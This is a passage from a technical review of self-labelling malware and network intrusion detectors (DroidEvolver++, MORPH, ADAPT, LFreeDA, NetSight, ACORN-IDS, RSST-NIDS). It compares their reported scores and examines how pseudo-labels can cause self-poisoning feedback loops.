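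1. The system compares each new app with a batch of apps to which a given model assigned the same label. If the new app doesn't resemble them enough, the system treats that model as ageing.
2. The models that are still "young" take a weighted vote on the app.
3. The result of the vote becomes the app's pseudo-label.
4. The ageing models train on the app with that label, and the system adds new features to its list as they appear.

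Xu and colleagues trained the five models on 6,286 apps from 2011 and then ran the system on 57,539 apps from the next five years. They reported an F1 score of 95.27, which fell by an average of 1.06% a year. In the fifth year, the score was about ten times that of MaMaDroid, the detector they chose for comparison.

Their collection held 33,294 benign apps and 34,722 malicious ones, so about half of it was malware. In the two Android collections that later researchers used to test self-training, malware makes up 4% and 7% of the test data. Because precision depends on the base rate, the proportion makes a large difference to the F1 score. For a detector that catches 95% of malware and flags 5% of benign apps, the arithmetic is as follows:

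| Share of malware | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95.0 |
| 10% | 68% | 79.2 |
| 4% | 44% | 60.3 |

The same detector looks excellent on a balanced collection and mediocre on a realistic one. The balanced collection also gives it much cleaner labels to learn from. If the detector trains on everything it flags, 5 of every 100 malware pseudo-labels are wrong on the balanced collection, compared with 56 on the realistic one.

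Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, reran DroidEvolver's evaluation after removing sources of bias. One of these, according to Alam and colleagues, was an unrealistic ratio of benign apps to malware. In the corrected evaluation, the detector deteriorated rapidly. Kan and colleagues found flaws in how it generated pseudo-labels and how it used them for updates, and concluded that the model was poisoning itself.

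A majority vote can produce a wrong label. Suppose a new family of malware imitates banking apps. Three of the five models classify the first specimen as benign and two classify it as malware, so the vote is "benign". If the system treats the two dissenting models as outdated, it retrains them on the specimen with that wrong label. All five models may then classify the second specimen as benign. The update has made the two correct models worse and removed the disagreement that might have alerted someone. Because all five models learned from the same initial apps, they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

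Kan and colleagues built a more robust version, DroidEvolver++, which keeps a buffer of recent apps and updates a model when the consistency of the model's predictions on them falls below a threshold. They also tested how well the updating tolerated different amounts of error in the pseudo-labels, and recommended adding methods to ensure that only high-quality labels are used for updates. They still considered pseudo-labelling promising where labelling capacity is limited, if designers take great care to avoid feedback loops. But Alam and colleagues report that DroidEvolver++ also deteriorates rapidly after a short period if it learns only from pseudo-labels.

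### The same model with and without updates

Measuring the harm from self-training requires running the same model with and without updates, because a detector that never retrains also gets worse as malware changes. *MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for DroidEvolver++ on Android apps from 2019 to 2021. The five linear models performed poorly once drift set in, even without updates. Updating them lowered the F1 score by a further 2.65%.

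This is the most direct evidence that self-labelling made a malware detector worse, but the effect is small. DroidEvolver++ had an average F1 score of 23.3. If that figure belongs to the updated version, the version without updates would have scored about 24 if the 2.65% drop is relative, or about 26 if it is in points. Most of the weakness therefore came from linear models that performed poorly on the newer apps. The comparison also covers only one collection, and the researchers do not report the variation between runs.

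They made a similar comparison for their own detector, a neural network also called MORPH. Each month, it selects predicted malware at random from all apps it rates as more than 60% likely to be malicious, so that the selection includes uncertain cases, which are more likely to be new. It then adds an equal number of apps it predicts are benign, starting with the most confident predictions. Every training batch contains as many examples with true labels as with pseudo-labels, and the two groups have equal weight in the loss, so the true labels keep half of the influence however many pseudo-labels the detector assigns.

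With these precautions, updating helped. MORPH's F1 score was 4.07% higher than that of the same network without updates on the Android apps, and 0.83% higher on EMBER, a collection of Windows programs. Its false negative rate was 14.78% lower on the Android apps and 5.74% lower on EMBER. The researchers saw slight signs of self-poisoning towards the end of the Android test, much later than in DroidEvolver++.

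Updating helped more when the initial training data were poorer. In one experiment on EMBER, the researchers trained the network on only the most common malware families and left the test data unchanged. With five families, updating raised the F1 score by 36.6%. The network detected more malware, but its false positive rate also rose, especially in later months.

Alam and colleagues attribute the difference between the two collections partly to their size. EMBER has about 100 times as many malware files per month as the Android collection, so a new family arrives in many variants. The old model recognises some of them, and these enter the training data with the correct label and help the next model recognise the rest. The Android collection may contain only a few apps from a new family. If the model misses them all, none enters the training data as malware. The researchers conclude that only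 human labelling can help with a family that differs greatly from everything the model was trained on. The nightly backup from the previous section poses the same difficulty for a network detector, except that benign traffic is labelled as an attack.

### How ADAPT selects and checks its labels

Alam and colleagues, a team that includes two of the MORPH researchers, introduced a later method called ADAPT in 2025. It works with several types of model, and they tested it mainly on XGBoost, random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) and neural networks. Each month, ADAPT goes through four steps.

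The first is to select pseudo-labels, with one threshold for malware and another for benign files. The previous section gave the base values and the reason for making the benign one stricter. ADAPT adjusts both thresholds every month. For malware, the rule is

$$\tau_m^{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\mu_m + (1-\lambda)\,\tau_m$$

where τ_m is the base threshold, μ_m is the average probability of malware among the files that the model classifies as malware that month, and λ determines how far the threshold follows this average. The rule for benign files has the same form.

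Suppose τ_m is 0.70 and λ is 0.3. In a month when μ_m is 0.90, the threshold is 0.76, and a file rated 74% likely to be malware stays out of the training data. If μ_m drops to 0.75 the next month, the threshold falls to 0.715, and a file with the same rating enters the training data labeled as malware. Alam and colleagues intend this, because lower confidence is a sign that malware has changed and the model needs recent examples. But the model's predictions may also have become less accurate, and then the lower threshold admits more wrong labels. The average μ_m also includes benign files that the model has misclassified as malware.

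In the second step, ADAPT creates altered copies of the training files, a technique called data augmentation. It replaces some features of a file with values from other files:

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot\hat{x} + m\odot x$$

Here x is the original list of features, x̂ is a list of values drawn from other files, and m is a random list of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the original value stays. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature. For example, a copy of a malicious app might keep its permissions but take one of its system calls from another app. This gives the model more variety to learn from, but a heavily altered copy may no longer fit its label. ADAPT takes the new values only from files of the same class. After the initial training, it also discards any copy that the current model would label differently.

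This check ensures that the model gives each altered copy the same label as the original, but it cannot establish whether that label was right. If the model has wrongly labelled a benign app as malware, an altered copy passes as long as the model labels it malware too. The copies may also combine features that no real program would have, as Alam and colleagues acknowledge.

The third step is mixup, which blends training examples to reduce overconfidence, as the previous section described. Random forests cannot train on a fractional label such as 0.7, so when a malware file is blended with a benign one for them, the blend gets the label of whichever file contributes more.

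Finally, ADAPT retrains the model on the original labelled data, the month's pseudo-labelled files, the altered copies and the blends. It does not reuse pseudo-labels from earlier months. It rebuilds tree-based models from scratch and continues training neural networks from their current state. A wrong label from March therefore affects April's tree-based model, but affects May's only through the labels that April's model assigns. This resembles the simple model of error growth in the previous section, where each label affects one round of training.

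Alam and colleagues removed one part at a time and tested on the first six months of an Android collection to measure how much each part contributed. The table gives F1 scores.

| Version of ADAPT | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83.6 | 86.7 | 85.2 |
| One fixed threshold | 80.8 | 86.4 | 81.2 |
| No altered copies | 82.3 | 85.6 | 84.8 |
| No mixup | 83.5 | 86.5 | 81.5 |

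Mixup matters a lot for the neural network and hardly at all for the other two. The XGBoost result is surprising because mixup clearly improved its calibration (the match between its confidence and its accuracy), yet this did little for its malware detection over six months. Better calibration might help only later, when wrong labels have had more time to accumulate, but this test was too short to show that.

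### Results on five datasets

The full comparison covers five datasets. Two of them take their names, Drebin and APIGraph, from the method used to describe the apps.

| Dataset | Type of file | Test period | Malware in test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Android apps | July 2020 to December 2021 | 3.9% |
| APIGraph | Android apps | July 2013 to December 2018 | 7.4% |
| BODMAS | Windows programs | April to September 2020 | 45.9% |
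| EMBER | Windows programs | February to December 2018 | 52.8% |
| PDF | PDF documents | Six weeks in 2012 | 13.0% |

For each of the three types of model, Alam and colleagues tested a version that never retrained, one with ADAPT, and one that retrained on true labels. The figures are F1 scores averaged over the test months (weeks for the PDF documents) and five runs.

| Model | Retraining | Drebin | APIGraph | BODMAS | EMBER | PDF |
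|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | None | 44.9 | 66.5 | 99.2 | 92.3 | 97.9 |
| XGBoost | ADAPT | 57.1 | 73.2 | 99.6 | 93.5 | 98.6 |
| XGBoost | True labels | 68.3 | 85.5 | 99.6 | 93.1 | 99.2 |
| Neural network | None | 40.9 | 57.0 | 98.2 | 88.1 | 97.4 |
| Neural network | ADAPT | 50.5 | 76.8 | 98.6 | 89.1 | 97.2 |
| Neural network | True labels | 74.6 | 89.0 | 98.8 | 90.0 | 97.6 |
| Random forest | None | 33.2 | 46.8 | 96.3 | 86.3 | 98.0 |
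| Random forest | ADAPT | 49.8 | 67.2 | 96.1 | 86.2 | 99.1 |
| Random forest | True labels | 53.4 | 78.9 | 96.6 | 87.1 | 98.8 |

ADAPT helped most on the Android apps, where drift had done the most harm. On Drebin it raised XGBoost's score from 44.9 to 57.1, just over half the distance to the 68.3 achieved with true labels. XGBoost's false positive rate fell from 0.66% to 0.24%, so self-training did not increase false alarms here. XGBoost still missed 56.6% of the malware, down from 65.6%. On the other three datasets, the models already did well without retraining, and ADAPT changed their scores by about one point or less. The improvement was statistically significant on all five datasets for XGBoost, but only on the two Android ones for random forests.

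F1 can rise even when one kind of error becomes more common. On APIGraph, XGBoost missed 42.7% of malware without ADAPT and 22.2% with it, but its false positive rate rose from 0.97% to 2.26%. If we apply these averages to the whole test set, the retrained model caught about 2,800 more malicious apps and falsely flagged about 2,300 more benign ones. If malware made up less than about 6% of the files, the same changes would add more false alarms than detections.

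On EMBER, XGBoost did slightly better with ADAPT than with true labels. Pseudo-labels can't be more accurate than true labels, so something else must explain the advantage. Alam and colleagues think it comes from altered copies and mixup, which the versions trained on true labels didn't use. These could also explain some of ADAPT's advantage over no retraining, and the table has no row for a model that received them without pseudo-labels. The table therefore supports the claim that ADAPT as a whole improves these detectors, but doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from pseudo-labels. MORPH's comparison is more informative about their effect, because the researchers ran the same neural network with and without updates and used neither altered copies nor mixup.

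ADAPT also uses true labels beyond those in its initial training data. Alam and colleagues tried 200 random combinations of settings for each method and chose the one that performed best on validation data with true labels. For the Android apps, the validation data covered the six months after the training period. The models did not train on those labels, but a company tuning its detector this way would have to pay for them. For EMBER, the researchers reused the settings from BODMAS, which is closer to what someone without extra labels for tuning could do.

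### Why some methods failed

Alam and colleagues ran four other self-training methods on the same data. The adaptive random forest adds and replaces trees as data arrive. It normally learns from true labels, so they gave it a confidence threshold and let it train on its own labels. MORSE is a neural-network method for malware data with unreliable labels. INSOMNIA was designed for network traffic, and the column below shows results for a modified version that combines XGBoost with a neural network. Each cell contains the F1 score, followed in brackets by the false positive and false negative rates in per cent.

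| Dataset | Adaptive random forest | DroidEvolver++ | INSOMNIA, modified | MORSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 34.0 (9.88 / 45.8) | 34.7 (7.84 / 47.1) | 49.8 (0.70 / 60.6) | 41.2 (4.50 / 54.7) |
| APIGraph | 61.1 (5.28 / 25.0) | 42.3 (0.33 / 65.6) | 68.1 (2.05 / 31.8) | 75.3 (1.82 / 22.2) |
| BODMAS | 97.5 (2.13 / 2.28) | 90.8 (15.1 / 1.83) | 97.2 (0.56 / 4.81) | 98.8 (0.48 / 1.73) |
| EMBER | 69.7 (91.8 / 1.78) | 76.9 (24.9 / 22.8) | 87.1 (6.06 / 18.5) | 89.8 (6.34 / 13.7) |
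| PDF | 29.7 (0.01 / 80.0) | 60.8 (19.3 / 0.28) | 88.2 (0.09 / 15.4) | 97.4 (0.12 / 4.16) |

The adaptive random forest failed in opposite ways on EMBER and the PDF documents. On EMBER it flagged 91.8% of the benign programs, while on the PDFs it missed 80% of the malware and flagged almost nothing benign. This resembles the failure of the radio receivers in the previous section, which could settle on "signal" or "noise" and then give that answer for every input. The F1 score of 69.7 on EMBER understates the problem, because more than half of the test files are malware and a detector that flagged every file would score about 69.

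Alam and colleagues suggest that self-poisoning and a high sensitivity to threshold settings, which came from BODMAS, may explain the poor EMBER results of the adaptive random forest and DroidEvolver++. They did not test the same adaptive random forest, with the same settings, left unchanged after its initial training. Without that comparison, we don't know whether it flagged 91.8% of benign programs because it had learned from its own errors or because it was badly set up for EMBER from the start.

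Whether a method appears to help also depends on the base model it is compared with. On BODMAS, MORSE scored 98.8, below XGBoost without retraining (99.2) but above a neural network without retraining (98.2). The neural network is the fairer comparison because MORSE is built on one, and against it MORSE shows a small improvement. The modified INSOMNIA beat plain XGBoost on both Android datasets but fell well behind it on the PDF documents, 88.2 against 97.9. INSOMNIA's two component models train each other, so no single row in the comparison is a proper baseline for it.

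DroidEvolver++ and the adaptive random forest update themselves one file at a time without going back to their first, correctly labelled examples, while INSOMNIA, MORSE and ADAPT include those examples in every round of retraining. The first two had the most severe failures in the table, but they also use different models from the other three, so the lack of original data may not be the cause.

### How much depends on the original labels?

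In a separate test of the role of the original data, Alam and colleagues compared two versions of ADAPT, both using XGBoost. The first retrained on the original labelled files and the new pseudo-labelled ones. The second retrained only on the pseudo-labelled files after its initial training. They chose the second version's settings in a separate search, so that settings meant for the first would not put it at a disadvantage.

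The second version did well for a while. In the first year of the Drebin test, its average F1 score was 11.3% higher than that of XGBoost without retraining and 1.76% lower than that of complete ADAPT. In the first 18 months of the APIGraph test, its average was 0.82% higher than that of the model without retraining and 3.97% lower than that of complete ADAPT.

Over the five and a half years of APIGraph, however, its average was 61.2, compared with 66.5 for XGBoost without retraining and 73.2 for complete ADAPT. A detector that had lost its original labels would therefore have done better over the full period if it had not retrained. This comparison is stronger evidence than the table of methods because both versions use the same type of model and procedure. However, it covers only one dataset over the long period, and the two versions have different settings, so the size of the effect may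 not carry over to other datasets.

A result like this would be easy to miss in a shorter test, because the version without original data still looked like an improvement after 18 months. The ranking of the other methods also depended on the length of the test. In the first year of APIGraph, XGBoost with ADAPT scored highest of three leading methods, at 83.7, ahead of the neural network with ADAPT (82.7) and MORSE (80.5), but it came last of the three over the full period. The modified INSOMNIA was fairly stable for two years and then declined sharply.

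Old examples become less useful over time because malware from the first year becomes less typical. But discarding what a model has learned since then can also hurt its performance. When Alam and colleagues ran the final models from the Drebin test on the first year of test data, the models did worse than those of that time had done. This loss of earlier knowledge is called catastrophic forgetting. It is not inevitable, since on APIGraph the final neural network did better on the first year than its predecessors. The researchers suggest keeping a balanced sample of confident pseudo-labels from intermediate months, though they have not tested this. It would help the model remember, but would also let wrong labels survive for more than one round.

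Errors did more damage when the models also had to name the malware family. With ten families and a benign class, a confident label can be wrong in more ways than with only two classes. On EMBER, XGBoost scored 62.4 without retraining. ADAPT raised this to 65.2, but MORSE scored 58.4, the modified INSOMNIA 52.7 and the adaptive random forest 11.0. The settings again came from BODMAS, where the differences were smaller.

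### Why scores from different studies don't match

Scores from the MORPH and ADAPT experiments are not directly comparable. DroidEvolver++ averaged 23.3 in the MORPH experiments and 34.7 in the ADAPT comparison, although both used Android apps from 2019 to 2021, described by the same 16,978 features. The test months differed, and for ADAPT the researchers had removed duplicate apps and searched for suitable settings. MORPH's average of 53.8 therefore doesn't show that this older method is better than the neural network with ADAPT, which averaged 50.5.

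*R+R* (2024) identifies three common causes of such discrepancies in Android malware research. Duplicate apps inflate scores, poorly tuned baselines make new methods look better than they are, and a model's random starting state changes its results between runs. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) also found striking differences in performance between two widely used Android datasets that covered the same period. In the most reliable comparisons, the same researchers changed one thing and kept the data fixed, such as testing DroidEvolver++ with and without updates or ADAPT with and without the original labels.

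### LFreeDA and learning from new files before labelling them

All the methods so far let an old model label new files. Li and Bertino (2025), in *LFreeDA*, argue that this wastes information, because the old model has learned nothing from the new files. Their Windows malware detector trains on labeled old files and unlabeled new files together before assigning pseudo-labels.

It first turns each program into a small greyscale picture, with each pixel's brightness representing one byte. A neural network then learns to describe each picture in two parts. One part should hold the features that old and new programs share, and the other should hold the features specific to one period. Training keeps the period-specific part as small as possible, but the two parts together must contain enough information to reconstruct the picture. A second network learns to predict from the shared part whether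 a program is old or new, and the first network learns to prevent this. Using only the shared part, a classifier learns from the true labels of the old programs and then labels the new ones.

LFreeDA next discards doubtful pseudo-labels. Like the other methods, it applies a confidence threshold, but it also removes programs that lie far from the rest of their supposed class. This second test can catch errors that the threshold would miss, such as a benign program that the model confidently labels as malware but that resembles no known malware. On average, the selection made the pseudo-labels 14% more accurate and kept over 55% of the new programs. Finally, LFreeDA trains a separate classifier on the old labels and the selected new ones. The best version uses control-flow graphs, maps of the paths a program can take as it runs.

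Li and Bertino tested LFreeDA on monthly collections of Windows malware from March to December 2024. Each month contained 81 to 126 families, of which 27% to 50% had not appeared the month before. LFreeDA improved accuracy by up to 12.6% and the F1 score by up to 11.1% over a model without adaptation. Its accuracy stayed within 4%, and its F1 score within 3.4%, of a model that had true labels for the new files. The method in *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* also looks for features that old and new malware share. When that method had 300 new files with true labels, LFreeDA matched it.

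LFreeDA did less well on a second dataset with very few examples of some classes. Li and Bertino found that it works best with at least 244 new examples of each class. That would be hard to achieve for a network detector, since a company may see only a handful of examples of a particular attack. They also assume that old and new data have the same possible labels, so the system cannot mark a sample as belonging to none of them.

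These results are not directly comparable with ADAPT's, because LFreeDA needs a continuing supply of true labels. In the monthly schedule that Li and Bertino describe, analysts have already labelled every month except the latest. A wrong pseudo-label from June can make the model misclassify July's files, but a true label should have replaced it by the next update. ADAPT went through five and a half years of APIGraph data without training on any new true labels. If the analysts fell several months behind, LFreeDA would have to adapt to a larger difference between old and new malware or treat its earlier pseudo-labels as true, which would make it a self-training detector.

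## Do self-labelling network detectors avoid the problem?

Network detectors have some advantages over the malware detectors of the previous section. A busy network produces thousands of flows an hour, so a new attack or a change in normal traffic usually comes in many variants. Having many variants seems to have helped self-training on Windows malware. Many network attacks also look nothing like ordinary traffic. When infected security cameras flood a website with requests, their traffic differs sharply from the video they normally send, so a detector is less likely to mislabel it. A detector that trains on its own network's traffic can also learn patterns specific to that network, which it cannot learn from another company's labels.

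Designers have also added safeguards. A detector can exclude doubtful traffic from training, stop learning during an alarm, or check its labels against a small set of verified benign flows. If these measures keep the spread factor low, the detector could adapt to a changing network for years without a reviewer. Several research groups say their detectors now work with few or no labels.

### INSOMNIA and estimated labels

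*INSOMNIA* (Andresini, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2021) describes a network detector that keeps updating its model as traffic drifts. It uses active learning to speed up updates and estimates labels to save reviewers' work. If active learning selects the cases the model is least sure of, an estimate from the same model would add little, so the label has to draw on other information. Alam and colleagues tested a variant on malware, using two models that trained each other, and got mixed results.

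To test INSOMNIA, the researchers adapted TESSERACT, a framework for evaluating malware detectors in time order, to network traffic. Time order matters because a detector trained on Thursday's traffic has an unfair advantage when tested on Wednesday's. They found that accounting for drift was vital for effective detection. That is a good reason to update a detector, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the detector loses when it trains on estimated labels instead of a reviewer's.

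### A detector that estimates its own trustworthiness

*Online Self-Supervised Deep Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Nakıp and Gelenbe, 2023) describes a framework that uses no reviewers. The framework assumes only that the first packet is benign. The detector then learns from its own decisions, and an estimate of its trustworthiness determines when it learns.

The detector is a small neural network that learns to reproduce three measurements of normal traffic: the total size of the last 500 packets, the average time between them, and the number of packets in the last 100 seconds. Its output y is the average difference between the actual and reproduced values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The framework treats y as the probability of an attack, although y measures how unusual the traffic is.

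The trust coefficient Γ (gamma) also runs from 0 to 1 and is the product of two factors:

$$\Gamma = C_{rep}\,C_{gen}$$

C_rep, or representativeness, measures how closely the packets used for training resemble the normal traffic observed so far. It compares the times between packets and the packet lengths, on the assumption that both follow exponential distributions. If λ_l is the packet rate in the training traffic and λ_o the rate in the observed traffic, the score for timing is

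$$\frac{\lambda_l}{\lambda_o}\,e^{\,1-\lambda_l/\lambda_o}$$

The length score has the same form, and C_rep is the average of the two. C_rep equals 1 if nothing has changed. If packets start arriving twice as fast but keep the same average length, the timing score drops to 0.82 and C_rep to 0.91.

C_gen estimates how well the detector can generalise from what it has learned:

$$C_{gen} = \tfrac12\left(1-\min\left(\tfrac{W}{N},1\right)\right)+\tfrac12\,\kappa$$

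W is the number of adjustable weights in the network and N is the number of packets it has trained on. With 36 weights, the expression in large brackets is 0.64 after 100 packets and 0.99 after 4,000. The other half, κ (kappa), is 1 minus a running average of the detector's error, weighted towards recent training rounds. Without separate validation data, that error is the average y of the packets the detector has just trained on.

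After a short initial phase, in which the detector updates packet by packet until Γ reaches 0.95, the framework works as follows.

1. A packet enters the next training batch as benign with probability Γ(1−y) and as an attack with probability Γy. Otherwise it stays out.
2. The detector trains on the batch if Γ has fallen below 0.95, the batch holds at least 100 packets, and y has averaged no more than 0.25 over the last ten packets. The version that Nakıp and Gelenbe tested learns only from the benign packets.
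3. If the average of y rises above 0.25, the framework discards the whole batch, because the packets just before an alarm may belong to the same attack.

The third rule is a sensible precaution against a sudden attack, but Γ does not depend on whether the labels are correct unless someone supplies validation data. If traffic from the intruder who copies a few hundred megabytes a day gets a y of 0.1 when Γ is 0.95, each of its packets has an 85.5% chance of entering the batch as benign. Once the detector has trained on them, N is larger, the training traffic looks more like the observed traffic, and the error on these packets has probably fallen. All three changes raise Γ, so the detector's measured trustworthiness can increase because it has learned to accept an attack.

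The nightly backup poses the opposite problem. If it raises y above 0.25, the framework discards the batch and the detector never learns that the backup is normal.

Nakıp and Gelenbe tested the detector on a recording from the Kitsune collection, in which the Mirai malware infects a network of small devices. The recording lasts just under two hours and contains 121,621 normal packets and 642,516 malicious ones. The detector found more than 99.5% of the malicious packets at a false positive rate of about 0.001%, or one or two false alarms. It had trained on only 4,161 packets, and its results were competitive with those of the same network trained in advance on about 83,000 packets known to be benign.

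This is strong evidence that a detector can learn normal traffic quickly without labels, at least when the attack is as conspicuous as Mirai. It is weaker evidence about long-term self-labelling, because the detector recognised the attack when it began and stopped updating. The test therefore did not show what happens when missed attacks enter the training data.

Results were less clear-cut when the task was to identify which devices the malware had compromised. Compared with the same method under a simpler learning schedule, the framework reduced the average false positive rate from 20.6% to 12.3%, but average recall also fell, from 90.3% to 60.6%. It did better on several other attacks, such as a flood of TCP connections, where it raised the median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of benign cases recognised) by 18%, to 91%.

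### NetSight and the gain of 11.72%

Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025) report in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Evolving Network Environments* that their detector, NetSight, which labels new traffic itself, improved the F1 score by up to 11.72% over methods that use manual labels.

NetSight needs labels at the start. It trains an autoencoder, a neural network whose encoder condenses each flow into a short list of numbers and whose decoder tries to rebuild the flow from that list. Training pulls the representations of normal flows together and pushes those of attacks away. NetSight then measures how similar each training flow is to the average normal flow, and fits one bell curve to the scores of normal flows and another to those of attacks. It does this separately for the encoder and the decoder.

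A new flow gets two provisional labels, one from each component, according to which curve makes its score more likely. NetSight keeps the label from the component that separates the two curves better. The measure of separation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for bell curves with means μ and standard deviations σ is

$$\text{KL} = \ln\frac{\sigma_n}{\sigma_a} + \frac{\sigma_a^2 + (\mu_a-\mu_n)^2}{2\sigma_n^2} - \frac12$$

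where n stands for normal and a for attack. Suppose every curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the encoder's curves are centred at 0.9 and 0.5, the decoder's at 0.9 and 0.7. The divergence is 8 for the encoder and 2 for the decoder, so NetSight uses the encoder's label for every flow.

NetSight computes these divergences once, from the original training data, so they show which component worked better on old traffic. If the network changes, the other component could become the better one, but the divergences would stay the same. The rule also labels every flow, even one that lies far from both curves. Such a flow gets the label of the wider curve, whose tail falls off more slowly. Attacks vary more than normal traffic, so their curve may well be the wider one, and the rule would then label a new backup job as an attack.

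When a statistical test indicates that traffic has changed, NetSight picks a small set of old and new flows that accounts for the change and trains a copy of the model on them. A penalty pushes the copy to keep the similarities that the old model had learned between flows. This guards against forgetting, but it also preserves any mistakes in the old model.

The researchers ran a test on Kyoto 2006+, a collection of traffic from Kyoto University. They trained each detector on data from 2007, adapted it to data from 2011, and tested it on four later sets. Two of the rivals, OWAD and SSF, received true labels for 5% of the new data. AOC-IDS labels new traffic itself. These are the F1 scores:

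| Test year | NetSight | SSF | OWAD | AOC-IDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 96.3 | 94.8 | 89.3 | 92.6 |
| 2012 | 95.4 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 90.0 |
| 2013 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 95.6 | 94.1 |

On the 2014 test set, every method had a balanced accuracy between 49% and 50%, no better than guessing. Attacks made up 85.87% of that set, so a detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of about 92. AOC-IDS's balanced accuracy fell steadily over the four years. Mousavipour and colleagues attribute the decline to its weaker components, but the comparison can't separate the effect of self-poisoning from that of ordinary model ageing.

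NetSight's 11.72% margin over OWAD comes from a harder test, in which the detectors trained on CICIDS2017, a widely used collection of staged attacks, and then adapted to a related collection from 2019. Its margin over SSF was 7.42%. However, the scores were low. NetSight had an F1 score of 41.8 at first and gained 1.43% from adapting, which puts it at 42 or 43. Attacks made up about 30% of the rebalanced 2019 data, so a detector that flagged every flow would have had an F1 score of about 47. NetSight's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.10 before adapting, a little better than chance. OWAD and SSF did worse than chance on this measure.

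NetSight was already ahead of the alternatives by an average of 14.27% before any detector had adapted, so its lead did not come from its pseudo-labels. It also started with information that OWAD lacked, because it had trained on more than 550,000 labelled attack flows, while OWAD learns only from normal traffic.

The test data are another reason for doubt. The 2019 collection contained very little normal traffic, so the researchers generated artificial flows from real ones, and these made up about 98% of the normal flows in the final collection. The researchers judged from plots that the artificial flows reproduced the original distribution accurately, but flows derived from known normal traffic contain few of the new, harmless patterns that cause false alarms on a working network.

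NetSight's results support a narrower claim than the headline figure suggests. On the Kyoto data, one round of self-labelling worked about as well as one round that used true labels for 5% of the flows.

### Clusters and a clean reference set

A different approach gives the detector some verified normal traffic with every update. *ACORN-IDS* (Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) divides each new batch of unlabelled traffic into clusters of similar flows, then assigns each flow from a small set known to be benign to the nearest cluster. It labels all the traffic in a cluster "normal" if the cluster receives at least one of these benign flows, and "anomalous" otherwise.

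Suppose a batch contains 200 flows from the new backup, and they form their own cluster. All 200 get the right label if the clean set includes a flow from that backup, and the wrong label otherwise. A single clean flow can therefore save a lot of labelling, but an attack similar enough to share its cluster can also be labelled "normal".

ACORN-IDS limits the damage by separating feature learning from detection. It uses the pseudo-labels to help train an autoencoder, which learns features that distinguish normal from anomalous traffic. The detector models normal traffic from the clean flows alone, using principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data in a few dimensions. It flags flows that this summary reproduces poorly. A wrong pseudo-label can therefore distort the features but cannot directly make an attack part of the normal profile. However, the system keeps some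 earlier flows and their pseudo-labels for later training, so a wrong label can last for more than one round.

Fuhrman and colleagues report that their system's average F1 score on five intrusion datasets was 62% higher than that of ADCN, the best comparable method without labels. Their system was also 58% better at detecting attack types it had not yet encountered.

The ACORN-IDS experiments simulated a changing network by dividing each dataset's normal traffic into clusters and using one cluster, with a different set of attack types, for each stage. The clean flows for each stage came from the same cluster as the normal traffic to be labelled, so every new kind of normal behaviour arrived with verified examples. On a real network, someone would have to notice that the backup had moved and add its new flows to the clean set, and until then those flows would count as anomalous. ACORN-IDS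 needs fewer labels from people, but it still depends on those labels for the changes that matter most.

### Confidence and stability over time

The final system, RSST-NIDS, also uses changes in traffic over time as evidence. Chattopadhyay, Reti and Schotten (2026) describe it in *Robust Semi-Supervised Temporal Intrusion Detection for Adversarial Cloud Networks*. They assume that benign traffic tends to be stable over time, while attacks introduce inconsistencies. The detector estimates the probability that each window, a short sequence of flows, is malicious.

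Pseudo-labels depend only on confidence. If the estimated probability is at or above a high threshold, the window gets the label "attack". If it is equally close to zero, the window gets the label "benign", and anything in between stays unlabelled. A further set of three checks determines which windows the researchers treat as consistently benign:

- the model's confidence is at least 95%;
- the model's estimate differs by no more than 0.05 from that of a "teacher", a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the model;
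- the estimates for the two windows before and the two after vary little, with a variance of at most 0.01.

Training pushes the model to give each window that passes nearly the same representation as the next window. In live use, later windows are not yet available, so the stability check uses earlier ones. These checks do not screen the pseudo-labels themselves, so a confident mistake can still enter the training data.

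The teacher is also not fully independent of the current model. At each training step it keeps 99% of its previous weights and takes 1% from the current model, so after about 69 steps its starting weights count for only half. It can expose a sudden change in the model's predictions, but not an error that both have shared for a long time. A steady transfer of stolen data might pass all three checks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the model could confidently misclassify slow attacks, and claim only to make evasion harder.

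They trained the model on CIC-IDS2017 (also written CICIDS2017) with few labels, then tested it on that collection and two others without changing the settings for the checks. They report that it consistently outperformed supervised and semi-supervised detectors. Testing on other collections helps show whether the model generalises. But training makes repeated passes through a fixed collection, so the test doesn't cover months of each model labelling traffic for the next.

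### How much does unlabelled traffic add?

A self-labelling detector can beat its rivals for reasons other than self-labelling, such as a better network architecture, better features or more initial labels. Apruzzese and colleagues compared nine methods on several kinds of threat detection, using the same labelling budget, and found only small gains from unlabelled data in some cases. Earlier research on images had already found that adding unlabelled data helped less than published figures suggested.

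The benchmark predates NetSight, ACORN-IDS and RSST-NIDS, so it does not rule out that newer methods do better, but its standard still applies to them. NetSight comes close to meeting that standard in its test on the 2019 data, which compares the same model before and after adaptation. Its gain of 1.43% fits the pattern.

Apruzzese and colleagues also warn about labels that researchers use but don't count. In one malware study, 700 additional labels improved a detector's performance by 20%, but the detector had started with more than 50,000. NetSight began the harder of its two tests with about 1.8 million labelled flows. Its claim to eliminate manual labelling applies only to updates, so a company installing it would still need the initial labels.

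### Why short recordings rarely show a loop

Most network datasets are much shorter than the malware collections. Medina-Arco, Magán-Carrión and colleagues (2024), in *Methodology for the Detection of Contaminated Training Datasets*, list the duration and origin of the common ones, including these:

| Dataset | Origin of the traffic | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | Generated in a laboratory | 31 hours |
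| CICIDS2017 | Generated in a laboratory | 5 days |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Generated in a laboratory | 10 days |
| UGR'16 | An internet provider's network | 6 months |
| Kyoto 2006+ | Mainly decoy machines | 9 years |

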